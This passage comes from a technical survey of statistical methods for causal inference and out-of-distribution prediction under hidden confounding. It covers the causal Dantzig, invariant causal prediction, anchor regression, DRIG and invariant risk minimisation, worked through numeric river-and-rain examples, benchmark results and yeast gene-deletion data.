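In the example, U = H + ε, and Cov(X, U) is 1 in both environments. When the variance of η rises from 1 to 4, Cov(X, Y) rises from 3 to 6 and Var(X) from 2 to 5. The estimate is (6 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 1, the true effect.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the constant covariance "inner-product invariance" and prove that it holds under additive interventions. All the structural equations must be linear and stay the same across environments. An environment may only add a term to the noise of the predictors, not to that of Y, and this term must be uncorrelated with the original noise. The original noise terms may be correlated in any way, which allows for hidden confounders. The graph may also contain feedback, even through Y.

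These conditions exclude some changes that seem harmless. Suppose the variance of the hidden temperature also rises, from 1 to 2. Cov(X, Y) is then 8 and Var(X) is 6 in the second environment, so the estimate becomes (8 − 3)/(6 − 2) = 1.25. The extra confounding in the second environment does not cancel, so the estimate includes it as part of the effect of rain.

The causal Dantzig requires the confounding to be equally strong in both environments, so it can give a wrong estimate when one of them is a randomized experiment. Suppose that in the second environment an experimenter sets X at random, with variance 5. Temperature no longer affects X there, so an ordinary regression in that environment gives the true effect, 1. But Cov(X, U) is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and the causal Dantzig returns (5 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 0.67.

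With one predictor and two environments, neither error is detectable from the result, because one equation with one unknown almost always has a solution. The residual-distribution test is safer when the variance of temperature changes, since no value of γ would pass with enough data. A third environment would also help the causal Dantzig. If the noise in X has variance 9 there and temperature again has variance 1, comparing it with the first environment gives (11 − 3)/(10 − 2) = 1. Because this differs from 1.25, at least one of the comparisons must violate the assumptions, but we can't tell which.

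Some measurement error cancels too. If the rain gauges add independent noise of variance 1 in both environments, Var(X) rises by 1 in each, so the difference in Var(X) between environments is unchanged. In a regression, this noise would bias the coefficient towards zero. Independent error in measuring Y can even differ between environments without biasing the estimate.

### Several predictors

Let G be the matrix of changes in the variances and covariances of the predictors from one environment to the other, and let Z be the vector of changes in their covariances with Y. The estimate is then

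β̂ = Ĝ⁻¹Ẑ

where the hats mark values computed from the sample. Least squares has the same form, with the variances and covariances themselves in place of their changes. If the means differ between environments, the method uses average products instead of covariances, after subtracting one common mean from all the data. Shifts in the means then contribute to the estimate as well.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the formula with a model that contains the earlier example, with X₂ as the confounded cause:

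X₂ = H + η₂  
Y = X₂ + H + ε  
X₁ = Y + X₂ + η₁  
X₃ = X₁ + H + η₃

The second environment raises the variance of each of η₁, η₂ and η₃ from 1 to 4. With unlimited data, the covariances change by these amounts:

| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 15 | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| X₂ | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| X₃ | 15 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

The first three columns are G and the last is Z. The column for Y is identical to the one for X₂, so the solution is a coefficient of 1 for X₂ and 0 for X₁ and X₃. The method correctly separates the cause of Y from two of its effects, one of which the confounder also influences. In a sample with 1,000 observations per environment, the estimates were −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03, and only the coefficient of X₂ differed significantly from zero.

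Identifying all the coefficients requires that some environment disturb every predictor directly. This is the condition in their Theorem 2, which also assumes that one environment is free of interventions and that no combination of the disturbances in an environment cancels exactly. Without hidden confounders, ICP can sometimes identify all the causes from a single well-placed intervention.

Suppose that the second environment disturbs only X₂. The disturbance raises Y by one unit and X₁ and X₃ by two units for every unit of X₂. The equations for β then reduce to

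2β₁ + β₂ + 2β₃ = 1

The true coefficients satisfy this, but so does β₁ = 0.5 with the other two set to zero, which would make an effect of Y its only cause. ICP leaves variables out when the environments are uninformative. The causal Dantzig lacks this protection, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it and similar estimators may select non-causal variables in that case.

### Confidence intervals and experiments

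If G is invertible and the variables have finite fourth moments, β̂ is approximately normal in large samples, so a 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In small samples the estimate is biased by an unknown amount, because the bias depends on the hidden confounding.

The intervals widen quickly as the environments become more alike, because the formula divides by the difference between them. In the example with one predictor and 100 observations per environment, the standard error is about 0.13 when the variance of η rises to 4. When the variance rises only to 1.5, the standard error is about 0.66, which is too large to distinguish the true effect from zero.

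Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data with two predictors and five hidden confounders. The table shows how often the intervals contained the first predictor's true coefficient, which was zero. Sample sizes are totals across both environments.

| Observations | Causal Dantzig, coverage | Causal Dantzig, average length | ICP, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93% | 65.79 | 92% |
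| 100 | 95% | 4.11 | 84% |
| 500 | 96% | 0.27 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 0.18 | 30% |

ICP's coverage gets worse with more data because its assumption of no confounding is false. The figures make this problem look somewhat worse than it is, because they exclude the samples in which ICP rejected every set and so gave no result, which happened often at the larger sample sizes. The causal Dantzig has good coverage at every sample size, but with 50 observations its intervals are far too wide to be useful. In a second model with four predictors, their average length at that sample size was over 11,000.

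Two further simulations compare the causal Dantzig with two-stage least squares, an instrumental-variables method, for a single predictor X. When the mean of X differed clearly between environments, two-stage least squares was more accurate in small samples, with a mean squared error of 0.07 against 0.46 for the causal Dantzig at 20 observations per environment. With 100 observations, both errors were about 0.01. When the mean changed only slightly but the variance changed a lot, the causal Dantzig's error was again about 0.01 with 100 observations, while that of two-stage least squares was above 1,800. The instrumental estimate divides by a change in means that can be close to zero by chance, and a few enormous values then dominate the average. These simulations satisfy the assumption of constant confounding, so they provide little evidence about performance on data that violate it.

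### Many predictors

If there are more predictors than observations, Ĝ has no inverse. The regularised causal Dantzig then minimises

|β₁| + … + |βₚ|, subject to every entry of Ẑ − Ĝβ being at most λ in absolute value

This favours solutions in which many coefficients are exactly zero. The name comes from the Dantzig selector, which Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced in 2007 for ordinary regression. The problem is a linear program, so a computer can solve it quickly, and λ is chosen by cross-validation.

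The error of each estimated coefficient shrinks in proportion to √(log p / n), where n is the size of the smaller environment. This is the same rate as in regression with many predictors. The rate holds only if the environments differ enough in the directions that matter for a sparse solution. This condition can hold even if some predictors are not disturbed in any environment, for instance when those predictors are uncorrelated with all the disturbed ones and are not causes of Y.

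Sparsity alone does not make up for missing interventions. In the case where only X₂ was disturbed, the sum of absolute coefficients is 1 for the true solution and 0.5 for the one that uses only X₁. With λ = 0 and unlimited data, the regularised method would therefore choose effects of Y over its cause. More generally, Zhang and colleagues argue that penalising the size of the coefficients shrinks them and can make the method select the wrong variables.

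Another option is to select variables with the lasso and then apply the unregularised formula. In a linear model with normal noise, an acyclic graph and faithfulness, regressing Y on all the predictors gives nonzero coefficients to all of Y's observed parents and children, even with hidden confounders. With enough data, the lasso should therefore keep the causes. However, this selection invalidates the usual p-values, because the data used for the tests also determine which coefficients to test.

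The yeast study applied the causal Dantzig with the 160 samples from normal cells as one environment and the deletion strains used for training as the other. The four predictions that the method selected most often all matched strong effects in held-out deletion experiments. Its ranking of gene pairs differed from ICP's, although the top predictions of both methods were accurate. This success is encouraging because deleting a gene may not be an additive disturbance, as the method requires, but it rests on very few pairs.

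### Hidden causes with a few states

Another approach is to model the hidden variable itself, which is feasible if it has only a few possible values. *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference in the Presence of Discrete Latent Variables* (Rune Christiansen and Jonas Peters, 2020) does this with switching regressions, in which each observation follows one of several linear equations and the data don't record which one.

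Suppose an upstream gate is sometimes open, and nobody records when. When it is closed, Y = X + ε. When it is open, water from a second valley also reaches the river, and Y = 2X + ε. If the gate is open on 20% of days in one environment and 60% in another, independently of the rain, the best single slopes are 1.2 and 1.6. Ordinary ICP rejects the true cause because these slopes differ. A switching regression fits two lines in each environment and, with enough data, finds slopes of 1 and 2 in both, so that only the proportion of days the gate is open differs between environments.

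A set of predictors now passes if the lines and their noise variances agree across environments, where the states can be matched in any order because they have no labels. The reported causes are again the variables common to all passing sets. Christiansen and Peters proved that, for linear equations with normal noise, this procedure controls the rate of false causes in large samples.

If the hidden state also influences the rain, it is a confounder. The lines stay the same, but the share of days in each state then depends on the amount of rain, so a model with constant shares is only an approximation. The analyst also has to choose the number of states. A continuously varying temperature, like H in the earlier example, does not fit a model with a fixed number of states.

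### A mixed-integer search

Zhang and colleagues state that their mixed-integer framework extends to hidden confounding if a different invariance score replaces the original one. In the confounded example, the original score is positive even for the true set, because the least-squares slope changes.

A natural candidate for the score would be the squared length of Z − Gβ, the quantity that the causal Dantzig sets to zero. For the set containing only rain, this is (3 − 3β)², which is zero at β = 1, while for the empty set it is 9. The score is a convex quadratic function of the coefficients, so branch and bound could search over sets without the shrinkage that an absolute-value penalty causes. The search would still need constant confounding and informative environments, because a better algorithm does not change what can be identified from the data. The error guarantee for the original test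 assumes no hidden confounders, so any new score needs its own proof.

### A Bayesian treatment

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, also assume that the covariance between the predictors and the target's noise is constant. They get the effect from differences in means and then estimate the confounding as a separate quantity. In environment e, where the predictors have mean μₑ and covariance matrix Σₑ, their model is

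Y = βᵀX + KᵀΣₑ⁻¹(X − μₑ) + noise

where β is the causal effect and K is the constant covariance. Both have prior distributions, which the data update to a posterior. The predictors' distribution may change in other ways between environments, and the changes need not be additive.

In the example, suppose the second environment raises the mean of X by 3 and leaves the variances unchanged. The mean of Y also rises by 3, so β = 1. The regression slope within each environment is 1.5, so confounding contributes 0.5. Since Var(X) is 2, K must be 1. The predicted slope for an environment where Var(X) is 5 is therefore 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, which matches the earlier table. The method mainly aims to make predictions of this kind.

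For p predictors without an intercept, the environments' mean vectors must span all p dimensions. An intercept raises the minimum number of environments to p + 1. According to García Meixide and Ríos Insua, the posterior for β is centred on the instrumental-variable estimate that uses the environment as the instrument, so the method needs as much variation in the means as two-stage least squares does.

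When the means differ too little, two-stage least squares becomes unstable, while the Bayesian posterior depends more on the prior. García Meixide and Ríos Insua present this as an advantage, but it also makes a lack of information harder to notice. Suppose there is one environment, all means are zero, and we use their simpler model for a single predictor, which has the term K(X − μ). The data then determine only β + K, which is 1.5 in the example. If β and K have the same prior, the posterior is centred on 0.75 for each, and this split comes entirely from the prior.

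To select causes, they draw values of each coefficient from the posterior and count how many are positive and how many are negative. A variable counts as a cause if the smaller group makes up less than a fraction α of the draws. They describe this as the first practical test of whether a variable is a cause under hidden confounding, although the causal Dantzig already provided p-values for the same hypothesis. The rule treats each predictor separately, so the chance of at least one false cause grows with the number of predictors, whereas ICP bounds that chance for the whole set of variables it selects.

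They prove that the posterior concentrates on the true values as the data in each environment grow, if the model is correct and the values are identifiable. They also state an exponential rate of convergence in total variation, a distance between distributions that ranges from 0 to 1. This second result gives no usable rate, because the posterior is continuous and a continuous distribution is always at distance 1 from a single point. The normal approximation they also cite implies the usual rate, with intervals that shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

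In simulations with 2 to 10 predictors, their nominal 95% prediction intervals contained between 90% and 96% of the new outcomes, compared with 80% to 91% for least squares. Each setting had only 24 runs, and the training environments differed in their means but had the same covariance matrix. The simulations did not measure how often variables were wrongly identified as causes.

They also applied the method to body mass index in Spain, with coastal provinces as the training environments and Madrid as the new one. The prediction intervals covered 95% of the outcomes in Madrid, and the method selected physical activity as the only cause. Least squares also gave a significant coefficient to being a former smoker. The analysis assumes that confounding is the same in every province and that the province affects body mass only through the measured habits. Diet could violate the second assumption,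 since it differs between regions. Sex, cholesterol and glucose were in the data, but the researchers treated them as hidden for the illustration, so including them would be a useful check.

### What each method assumes

Except for the mixed-integer search, whose assumptions depend on the score, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | What may be hidden | What the environments may change | What must stay the same |
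|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-distribution ICP | Any confounders that the environment does not affect | The predictors, in any way, including how hidden variables act on them | The target's equation and the distribution of everything else that affects it |
| Two-stage least squares | The same | The means of the predictors, in at least as many independent ways as there are predictors | The linear effects on the target and the average of all other influences on it |
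| Causal Dantzig | Confounders with linear effects | The predictors' noise, by adding uncorrelated terms | All the equations and the covariance between the predictors' noise and the target's |
| Switching regressions | A direct cause of the target with a few states | The predictors and how often each state occurs | The target's linear equation within each state |
| García Meixide and Ríos Insua | Confounders whose influence on the target is linear in the predictors | The distribution of the predictors, including enough differences in their means | The target's equation and the covariance between the predictors and its noise |

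## Prediction in new environments

A coefficient that differs from the causal effect can give better forecasts. In the example with hidden temperature, one more unit of rain raises the river by one unit, but the least-squares slope of 1.5 gives a smaller error as long as conditions stay the same. Someone who only needs forecasts cares about the error in the environments where they will apply the forecasting rule, and the data usually don't include most of those.

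Bühlmann writes this aim as a worst-case problem. For a class 𝓕 of environments, seen and unseen, we look for the coefficients b that solve

min_b max_{e ∈ 𝓕} E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²]

If 𝓕 contains only the training distribution, the solution is least squares. If 𝓕 contains arbitrarily strong interventions on the predictors, but none that act on Y or change its equation, the solution is the vector β of causal coefficients. To see why, suppose that there are no hidden confounders and that an intervention sets the predictors to the values a. The error of the rule b is then

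Var(ε) + (a(β − b))²

The second term is always zero when b = β, but for any other b, some choice of a makes it as large as we like. In linear models, the result also holds with a hidden confounder, as long as no environment changes the confounder's distribution.

Using only the cause gives this protection, but it can make predictions less accurate. The rain rule has an error of 1 whether or not the gauge is damaged. In the original river data, the best rule with both predictors, one third of the rain plus two thirds of the gauge reading, has an error of only 0.33, so someone with a well-maintained gauge would triple their error by using only the rain. Damage to the gauge raises the second rule's error to 3.67, but the gauge's noise has to double before the rain rule becomes the better of the two.

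### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise between least squares and the causal coefficients, and they allow hidden confounders. Their method needs an "anchor" A, an observed variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the environment label. Let P_A(Z) be the best linear prediction of Z from A. Anchor regression minimises

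E[((Y − Xb) − P_A(Y − Xb))²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − Xb))²]

If A is the environment label, P_A(Y − Xb) is the average residual in each environment. The first term is the error within environments, and the second measures how far the average residuals are from zero. The analyst chooses γ. At γ = 0, the solution minimizes only the error within environments. At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the solution is least squares. As γ grows, the solution approaches two-stage least squares, which gives the causal effect if the anchor is a valid instrument. To compute the solution, we only need to multiply the part of each variable that A predicts by √γ and run an ordinary regression.

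Take the confounded river again, with average rainfall one unit below its overall mean in one environment and one unit above it in the other:

X = A + H + η  
Y = X + H + ε

Here A is −1 or 1, and H, η and ε are independent with variance 1. The residual is

Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H + (1 − b)η + ε

Only the first term depends on A, so the objective is

(2 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)²

and its minimum is at b = (3 + γ)/(2 + γ). The coefficient is 1.5 for γ = 0, 4/3 for γ = 1 and 8/7 for γ = 5, and it approaches the causal effect, 1, as γ grows.

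Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals a worst-case error. In the example, suppose a new environment replaces A by a fixed shift v. The value of the objective at γ is the largest error over all shifts with v² ≤ γ, so minimizing it at γ = 5 minimizes the largest error over shifts of up to about 2.24 units in either direction. The table gives the error of each rule for several shifts.

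| Rule | No shift | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0, coefficient 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 7.75 |
| γ = 1, coefficient 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 4.33 |
| γ = 5, coefficient 1.14 | 1.76 | 1.78 | 1.84 | 2.27 |
| Causal effect, coefficient 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Least squares predicts better than the causal coefficient until the shift is twice as large as any in the training data. With γ = 5, the causal coefficient predicts worse for shifts of up to about 3.5.

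In general, the theorem covers all shifts v of the predictors, the target and the hidden variables that satisfy

vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

where M contains the effects of the anchor on these variables, and ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. In words, a new environment may move the variables only in directions in which the anchor moved them in training, and γ limits how far. If the training environments differ only in rainfall, no value of γ protects against a damaged gauge.

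The anchor may act on the target or on the hidden confounder, which most methods for estimating causal effects do not allow. Suppose the environments differ in temperature instead, so that H = A + ν and X = H + η, with the same equation for Y. The anchor solution is then (3 + 2γ)/(2 + γ), which moves away from the causal effect and approaches 2 as γ grows. If the average temperature in a new environment is t, the causal coefficient has an error of 2 + t², while a coefficient of 2 has an error of 2 for every t. The coefficient of 2 predicts well because it accounts for both the rain and the river, which are both higher in a warm environment. In a similar example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that the causal effect predicted worse than least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift in the confounder. Which coefficient is optimal in the worst case therefore depends on which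 variables will shift and how far.

### Changes in variance

Anchor regression only uses differences in means. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend it to other changes in the noise with a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). With Rₑ(b) for the mean squared error in environment e, DRIG minimises

R_min(b) + γ Σₑ ωₑ (Rₑ(b) − R_min(b))

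where R_min is the smallest error in any environment and the weights ωₑ add up to 1. The theory assumes a reference environment in which the noise has the smallest second moments (averages of squares and products). That environment then has the smallest error for every b. At γ = 0, DRIG is least squares in the reference environment, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. With two environments and γ tending to infinity, it becomes the causal Dantzig.

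Suppose that X = H + η and Y = X + H + ε, and that the second environment raises the variance of η from 1 to 4. The average residual is zero in both environments, so anchor regression returns 1.29 whatever the value of γ. With equal weights, the DRIG objective is

(2 − b)² + (1 + 1.5γ)(1 − b)² + 1

This equals the error in an environment where η has variance 1 + 1.5γ. With γ = 5, the coefficient is 1.11 and the rule has the smallest worst-case error over variances up to 8.5, although the largest variance in the training data was only 4.

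Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG protects against shifts in strictly more directions than anchor regression whenever the variances change. If only the means change, the two methods give the same result. DRIG also allows the environments to act on the target and hidden variables, but then it doesn't generally recover the causal effect.

In both methods, the analyst has to choose γ by guessing how large future shifts will be. Shen and colleagues suggest tuning γ on data from the new environment if any are available.

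### Invariant risk minimisation

In an image, no single pixel is a cause of the label, so testing sets of pixels for invariance makes little sense. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore apply the idea to learned features. Their method, IRM, looks for a representation Φ that turns the raw input into features, and a predictor w that uses these features. It solves

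minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), subject to: in every training environment, no other predictor based on Φ has a smaller error than w

ICP tests many sets of the given variables, while IRM fits only the most accurate model that satisfies its constraint, without a test or an error guarantee. IRM's constraint is also weaker. With squared error, it requires only the average of Y given the features to be the same in every environment, while ICP requires the whole conditional distribution to be the same.

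The constraint contains an optimisation problem for each environment, which makes it impractical for neural networks. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² at w = 1]

The penalty is zero if multiplying all predictions by a constant slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error in any environment.

According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main guarantee for IRM covers linear representations and predictors. If the training environments are diverse enough, the predictor that IRM finds is invariant in all environments. River data that differ only in rainfall are not diverse enough, so IRM, like EILLS, selects the rule that uses both rain and gauge, which fails when the gauge breaks.

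In some settings, IRM has an advantage over empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training method, which fits one model to the pooled data and ignores the environments. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) proves that ERM stays biased if the inputs include confounders or effects of the target, while a version of IRM comes close to the desired predictor as the data grow. The proof needs its own assumptions about the environments.

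*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) proves that IRM can fail by constructing a nonlinear predictor that nearly satisfies the penalty in training but behaves like ERM on sufficiently shifted data. For the river, such a predictor could depend on the gauge only when its readings fall outside the range seen in training. The penalty doesn't rule this out because it is computed only on the training data.

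*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) identifies a gap between the full constraint and the practical one that can matter even in very simple problems. Suppose the target Y and two features, X₁ and X₂, are each −1 or 1. X₁ equals Y in 90% of cases in every environment. X₂ equals Y in 80% and 75% of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10% of cases in a new one. The features are independent given Y. The table compares the squared errors of three linear rules.

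| Rule | Training, 80% | Training, 75% | New, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant: 0.8X₁ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRMv1 with a very strong penalty: 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂ | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| ERM: 0.692X₁ + 0.246X₂ | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

For squared error, the penalty on a rule f is zero if E[Yf] = E[f²]. The second rule satisfies this condition no matter how often X₂ agrees with Y, so adding more environments would never rule it out. IRMv1 selects the second rule over the invariant rule because the second rule has a smaller training error, but it does worse than ERM in the new environment. The full constraint would exclude it because the average of Y for a given prediction differs between the environments.

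A model that always predicts zero also satisfies the penalty. This may explain a result in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), where one way of optimising IRMv1 gave a training and test loss of 0.69 on all three classification problems, the same as a model that gives both classes a probability of 50%. On one of these problems, a different optimiser reduced the test loss to 0.47 and a new penalty reduced it to 0.29, close to the 0.24 of a model given the right features.

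Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, show that the IRM penalty measures the total variation of the error as the predictor w changes. They replace the squared gradient with the gradient's absolute size, as is common in image denoising. But a better penalty does not add the missing environments. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, report that ERM still frequently beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. They attribute this to the available environments, which usually don't identify the invariant features, and to the features themselves, which may predict poorly in the environment of interest even when they are identified.

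### A test on sixteen prediction tasks

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested the idea without using an algorithm to find the causes. It covered 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each naturally divided into environments. For each task, the researchers sorted the features using published research and, for the hospital data, a doctor's advice. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the target, and it is hard to argue that the target influences them. "Arguably causal" features include these and others that plausibly influence the target, even if the target may also influence them. In the diabetes task, education and former smoking count as causal, obesity and diet as only arguably causal, and high blood pressure as an effect.

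They then trained standard models, such as boosted trees and neural networks, on each group of features and measured accuracy in the training environments and in a new one. The main comparison used 42,000 models. It gave these results:

- Models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new environments in all 16 tasks, up to sampling error. Arguably causal features did better than causal ones in all 16.
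- In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal features. Causal features had the smaller drop in only one task, where their models simply predicted the most common class.
- In all five tasks with known effects of the target, adding these effects to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment.
- In eight tasks with enough environments, IRM and four related methods never improved on standard models with the arguably causal features.
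- ICP reported causes in only one of the six tasks on which the researchers ran it.

Mistakes in classifying features as causal are unlikely to explain the pattern. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal ones and drew 500 random subsets per task. Almost no subset beat the full set of features. The exception was the task of predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, where models did better without the feature for the skill being tested, although that skill is clearly a cause.

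These results are strong evidence against choosing features by causal knowledge in data of this kind, but weaker evidence about invariance itself. Many of the causal sets are very incomplete. In the hospital mortality task, only five of 7,491 features count as causal, so most influences on the target are hidden. The environments may also act on the target directly. The unemployment task divides people by education and the hypertension task by body mass index, and each is a likely cause of that task's target. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory but cast doubt on whether its assumptions hold in such data. They ask proponents of causal methods to provide real benchmarks on which these methods succeed.

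They also suggest a reason why using all the features works well. If the environments differ only in how often each combination of features occurs, the best classifier is the same in every environment. The full set of features is then invariant, so there is no reason to drop any.

### Hidden confounders that shift

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* by examining three tasks with especially large gaps between the causal and full models. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relation to the target, while many non-causal features were stable. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels are wrong or there are unmeasured confounders.

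This evidence is suggestive, but a true cause can look unstable when examined alone. In the earlier model with two parents, the slope of Y on X₂ fell from 1.5 to 1.2 although both effects stayed constant. The simulation is less informative. It generates the target from one stable feature and several others whose coefficients change sign in the test data, where the stable feature alone predicts better. Because the features that change sign are part of the target's own equation, this result shows that reversals harm prediction, but not that effects of the target are more likely to reverse than its causes.

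*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) attributes the results to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. The river example shows how this could work. Let X = H + η and Y = X + H + ε, and let the average temperature in the new environment be t. Suppose we also have a thermometer reading T, which equals H plus noise with variance 0.25 and has no effect on the river. The table compares the causal coefficient with the best rules from a training environment where the average temperature is zero.

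| Rule | Error | Error at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effect: X | 2 + t² | 11.00 |
| Least squares on rain: 1.5X | 1.5 + t²/4 | 3.75 |
| Least squares on rain and thermometer: 1.17X + 0.67T | 1.17 + t²/36 | 1.42 |

The non-causal reading improves prediction in the old environment, and even more in the new one, because it is a proxy for the missing cause. None of the predictor sets is invariant here, so searching for an invariant model would discard useful information.

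Reddy and colleagues compared five methods on benchmark data using the feature groups of Nastl and Hardt. For XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, average accuracy in new environments was 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. For IRM, it was 61.2%, 63.0% and 64.9%. The other three methods did slightly better with arguably causal features than with all features. Except for IRM, then, most of the gain came from adding the arguably causal features, and the remaining features helped little.

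There is weaker evidence that hidden confounding is the reason. Reddy and colleagues estimate how much information the environment adds about the target once the features are known, and get values of about 2 in seven of eight data sets. A yes-or-no target contains at most one bit of information, so these estimates can't be right. Even a correct positive estimate could result from either a shifting confounder or an environment that acts on the target directly.

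They conclude from their theory that models should learn relationships specific to each environment. The theory implies that, under shifting confounding, the features carry as much information about the target when the environment is unknown as when it is known. This is not true in general. Let X = −H + η and Y = X + 1.25H + ε, where all variables are normal and η has variance 1. If H has variance 1 within each environment and its mean varies across environments with variance 3, X and Y are independent in the pooled data but positively correlated in every environment.

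The practical suggestion is still useful. Reddy and colleagues add summaries of each environment, such as the average of X, to the inputs. In the river example, average rainfall in the new environment equals the average temperature t, so the rule

2 × (average of X) + 1.5 × (X − average of X)

has an error of 1.5 for every t. But this works only if temperature is the reason for the difference in rainfall. If η has shifted instead, the correct coefficient on the average is 1, which is what García Meixide and Ríos Insua assume when they use unlabelled data from a new environment. Measurements of X alone may not tell us which of the two has happened.

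### Using a few labelled observations

Measurements of the target in the new environment can settle such questions. Kostin and colleagues ask how many are needed. Their example is predicting skin cancer from its causes and two symptoms in a population with a different skin tone. One symptom is known to change with skin tone, and the other might. Causal knowledge leaves two candidate sets of predictors, the causes alone and the causes with the second symptom. The analyst fits a linear model with each set on the plentiful old data and uses n labelled observations from the new population to choose between the models.

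The difficulty of choosing between candidates depends on the gap between their errors in the new environment. Kostin and colleagues prove that a careful procedure can exploit the better candidate if the gap is larger than about log(number of candidates)/n, where n is the number of observations from the new environment, provided that the old data are plentiful and the predictors' distribution has not changed too much. Simple cross-validation may need a gap of order 1/√n. Ignoring constants, with 100 observations their procedure can detect a gap of about 0.01, but cross-validation may need a gap of 0.1. If the gap is much smaller than 1/n, no procedure can reliably find the better candidate, even with unlimited old data.

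In favourable cases, this reduces the number of labelled observations needed from the order of d/κ to the order of d, where d is the number of predictors and κ is the acceptable excess error. Large interventions produce large gaps between the candidates, so causal knowledge helps most when the new environment is very different from the old ones. The procedure also limits the error when none of the candidates predicts well, because it compares them with a model fitted only to the new observations.

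## Results on simulated and real data

On the prediction tasks that Nastl and Hardt assembled, ICP selected variables as causes in only one case out of six, and no experiment could show whether that selection was right. ICP's selections are easier to check in simulations, where the researchers choose the causes, and in data that include separate experiments on the selected variables.

### Random linear models

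Peters and colleagues drew 100 scenarios at random and generated 1,000 data sets from each. Every data set came from a linear model with normal noise and 5 to 40 variables, one of which was the target. Each data set contained one environment without interventions and one with them, and each environment had 100 to 500 observations. The interventions scaled the noise of some variables, and in about a third of the scenarios they also changed coefficients.

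At α = 0.05, ICP reported a false cause in no more than about 5% of the data sets in any scenario, and often in fewer. Every rival method reached error rates of 40% or more in some scenarios. The ranking was different when the aim was to recover the exact set of parents:

| Method | How it uses the two environments | Scenarios in which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| LiNGAM | Pools them and exploits noise that is not normal | 54 |
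| ICP (Method I) | Compares them without knowing where the interventions acted | 23 |
| GIES | Searches for a graph, knowing where the interventions acted | 14 |
| GES | Searches for a graph, treating all the data as observational | 3 |

The paper doesn't report which method did best in the other six scenarios. Ordinary regression on the pooled data did worse than LiNGAM, ICP and GIES in all 100 scenarios.

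LiNGAM requires noise that is not normal. Every simulated noise term was normal, but pooling two environments with different noise variances produces a mixture that is not, which helps explain LiNGAM's success. LiNGAM also assumes that the noise terms are independent, and pooling violates this because all the noise terms in an observation come from the same environment. Peters and colleagues point out that no theory justifies using LiNGAM this way.

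The scores for exact recovery are hard to interpret because many targets had no parents. Judging from the published settings, this was about 40% of targets on average, so a method that always returned the empty set would have been exactly right about 40% of the time. García Meixide and Ríos Insua describe the statistical power of ICP and its relatives as poorly understood, and these scores do little to clarify it.

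The result on false causes is more impressive than it looks because ICP kept its error rate even though the settings allowed interventions on the target itself, which should have happened in about 45% of cases. In an earlier example, doubling the target's noise led ICP to wrongly select an effect of the target as a cause in more than half of all samples. Such errors are evidently much rarer in random models of this kind.

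However, the simulations included no hidden variables. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated hidden confounders, the coverage of ICP's intervals fell to 30% in the largest samples. The random graphs may also have been too easy. In the published discussion, Kuang-Yao Lee, Tianqi Liu and Hongyu Zhao asked whether these graphs were simpler than real gene networks, in which a few hub genes have many connections.

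Correlated predictors make the causes harder to find. Wenliang Pan and Canhong Wen simulated ten predictors, including three causes of the target and one effect of it. As they raised the correlation between neighbouring predictors from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, ICP found a smaller share of the true causes.

### Gene deletions in yeast

The yeast data that Kemmeren and colleagues published in 2014 allow a much better check of ICP than most real data. They contain the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of normal cells and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. If ICP reports gene A as a cause of gene B, and the data include a strain without gene A, researchers can check whether gene B's activity changed in that strain.

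Peters and colleagues used the normal cells as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. To check predictions on data not used to find them, they divided the deletions into three groups and made predictions about each group using only the other two. They also left out any strain that lacked the target gene. For each target, they preselected ten genes with boosting (a regression method that builds a model in small steps), then used ICP to test the 176 sets of up to three of these genes. They kept only the results in which ICP identified a single cause.

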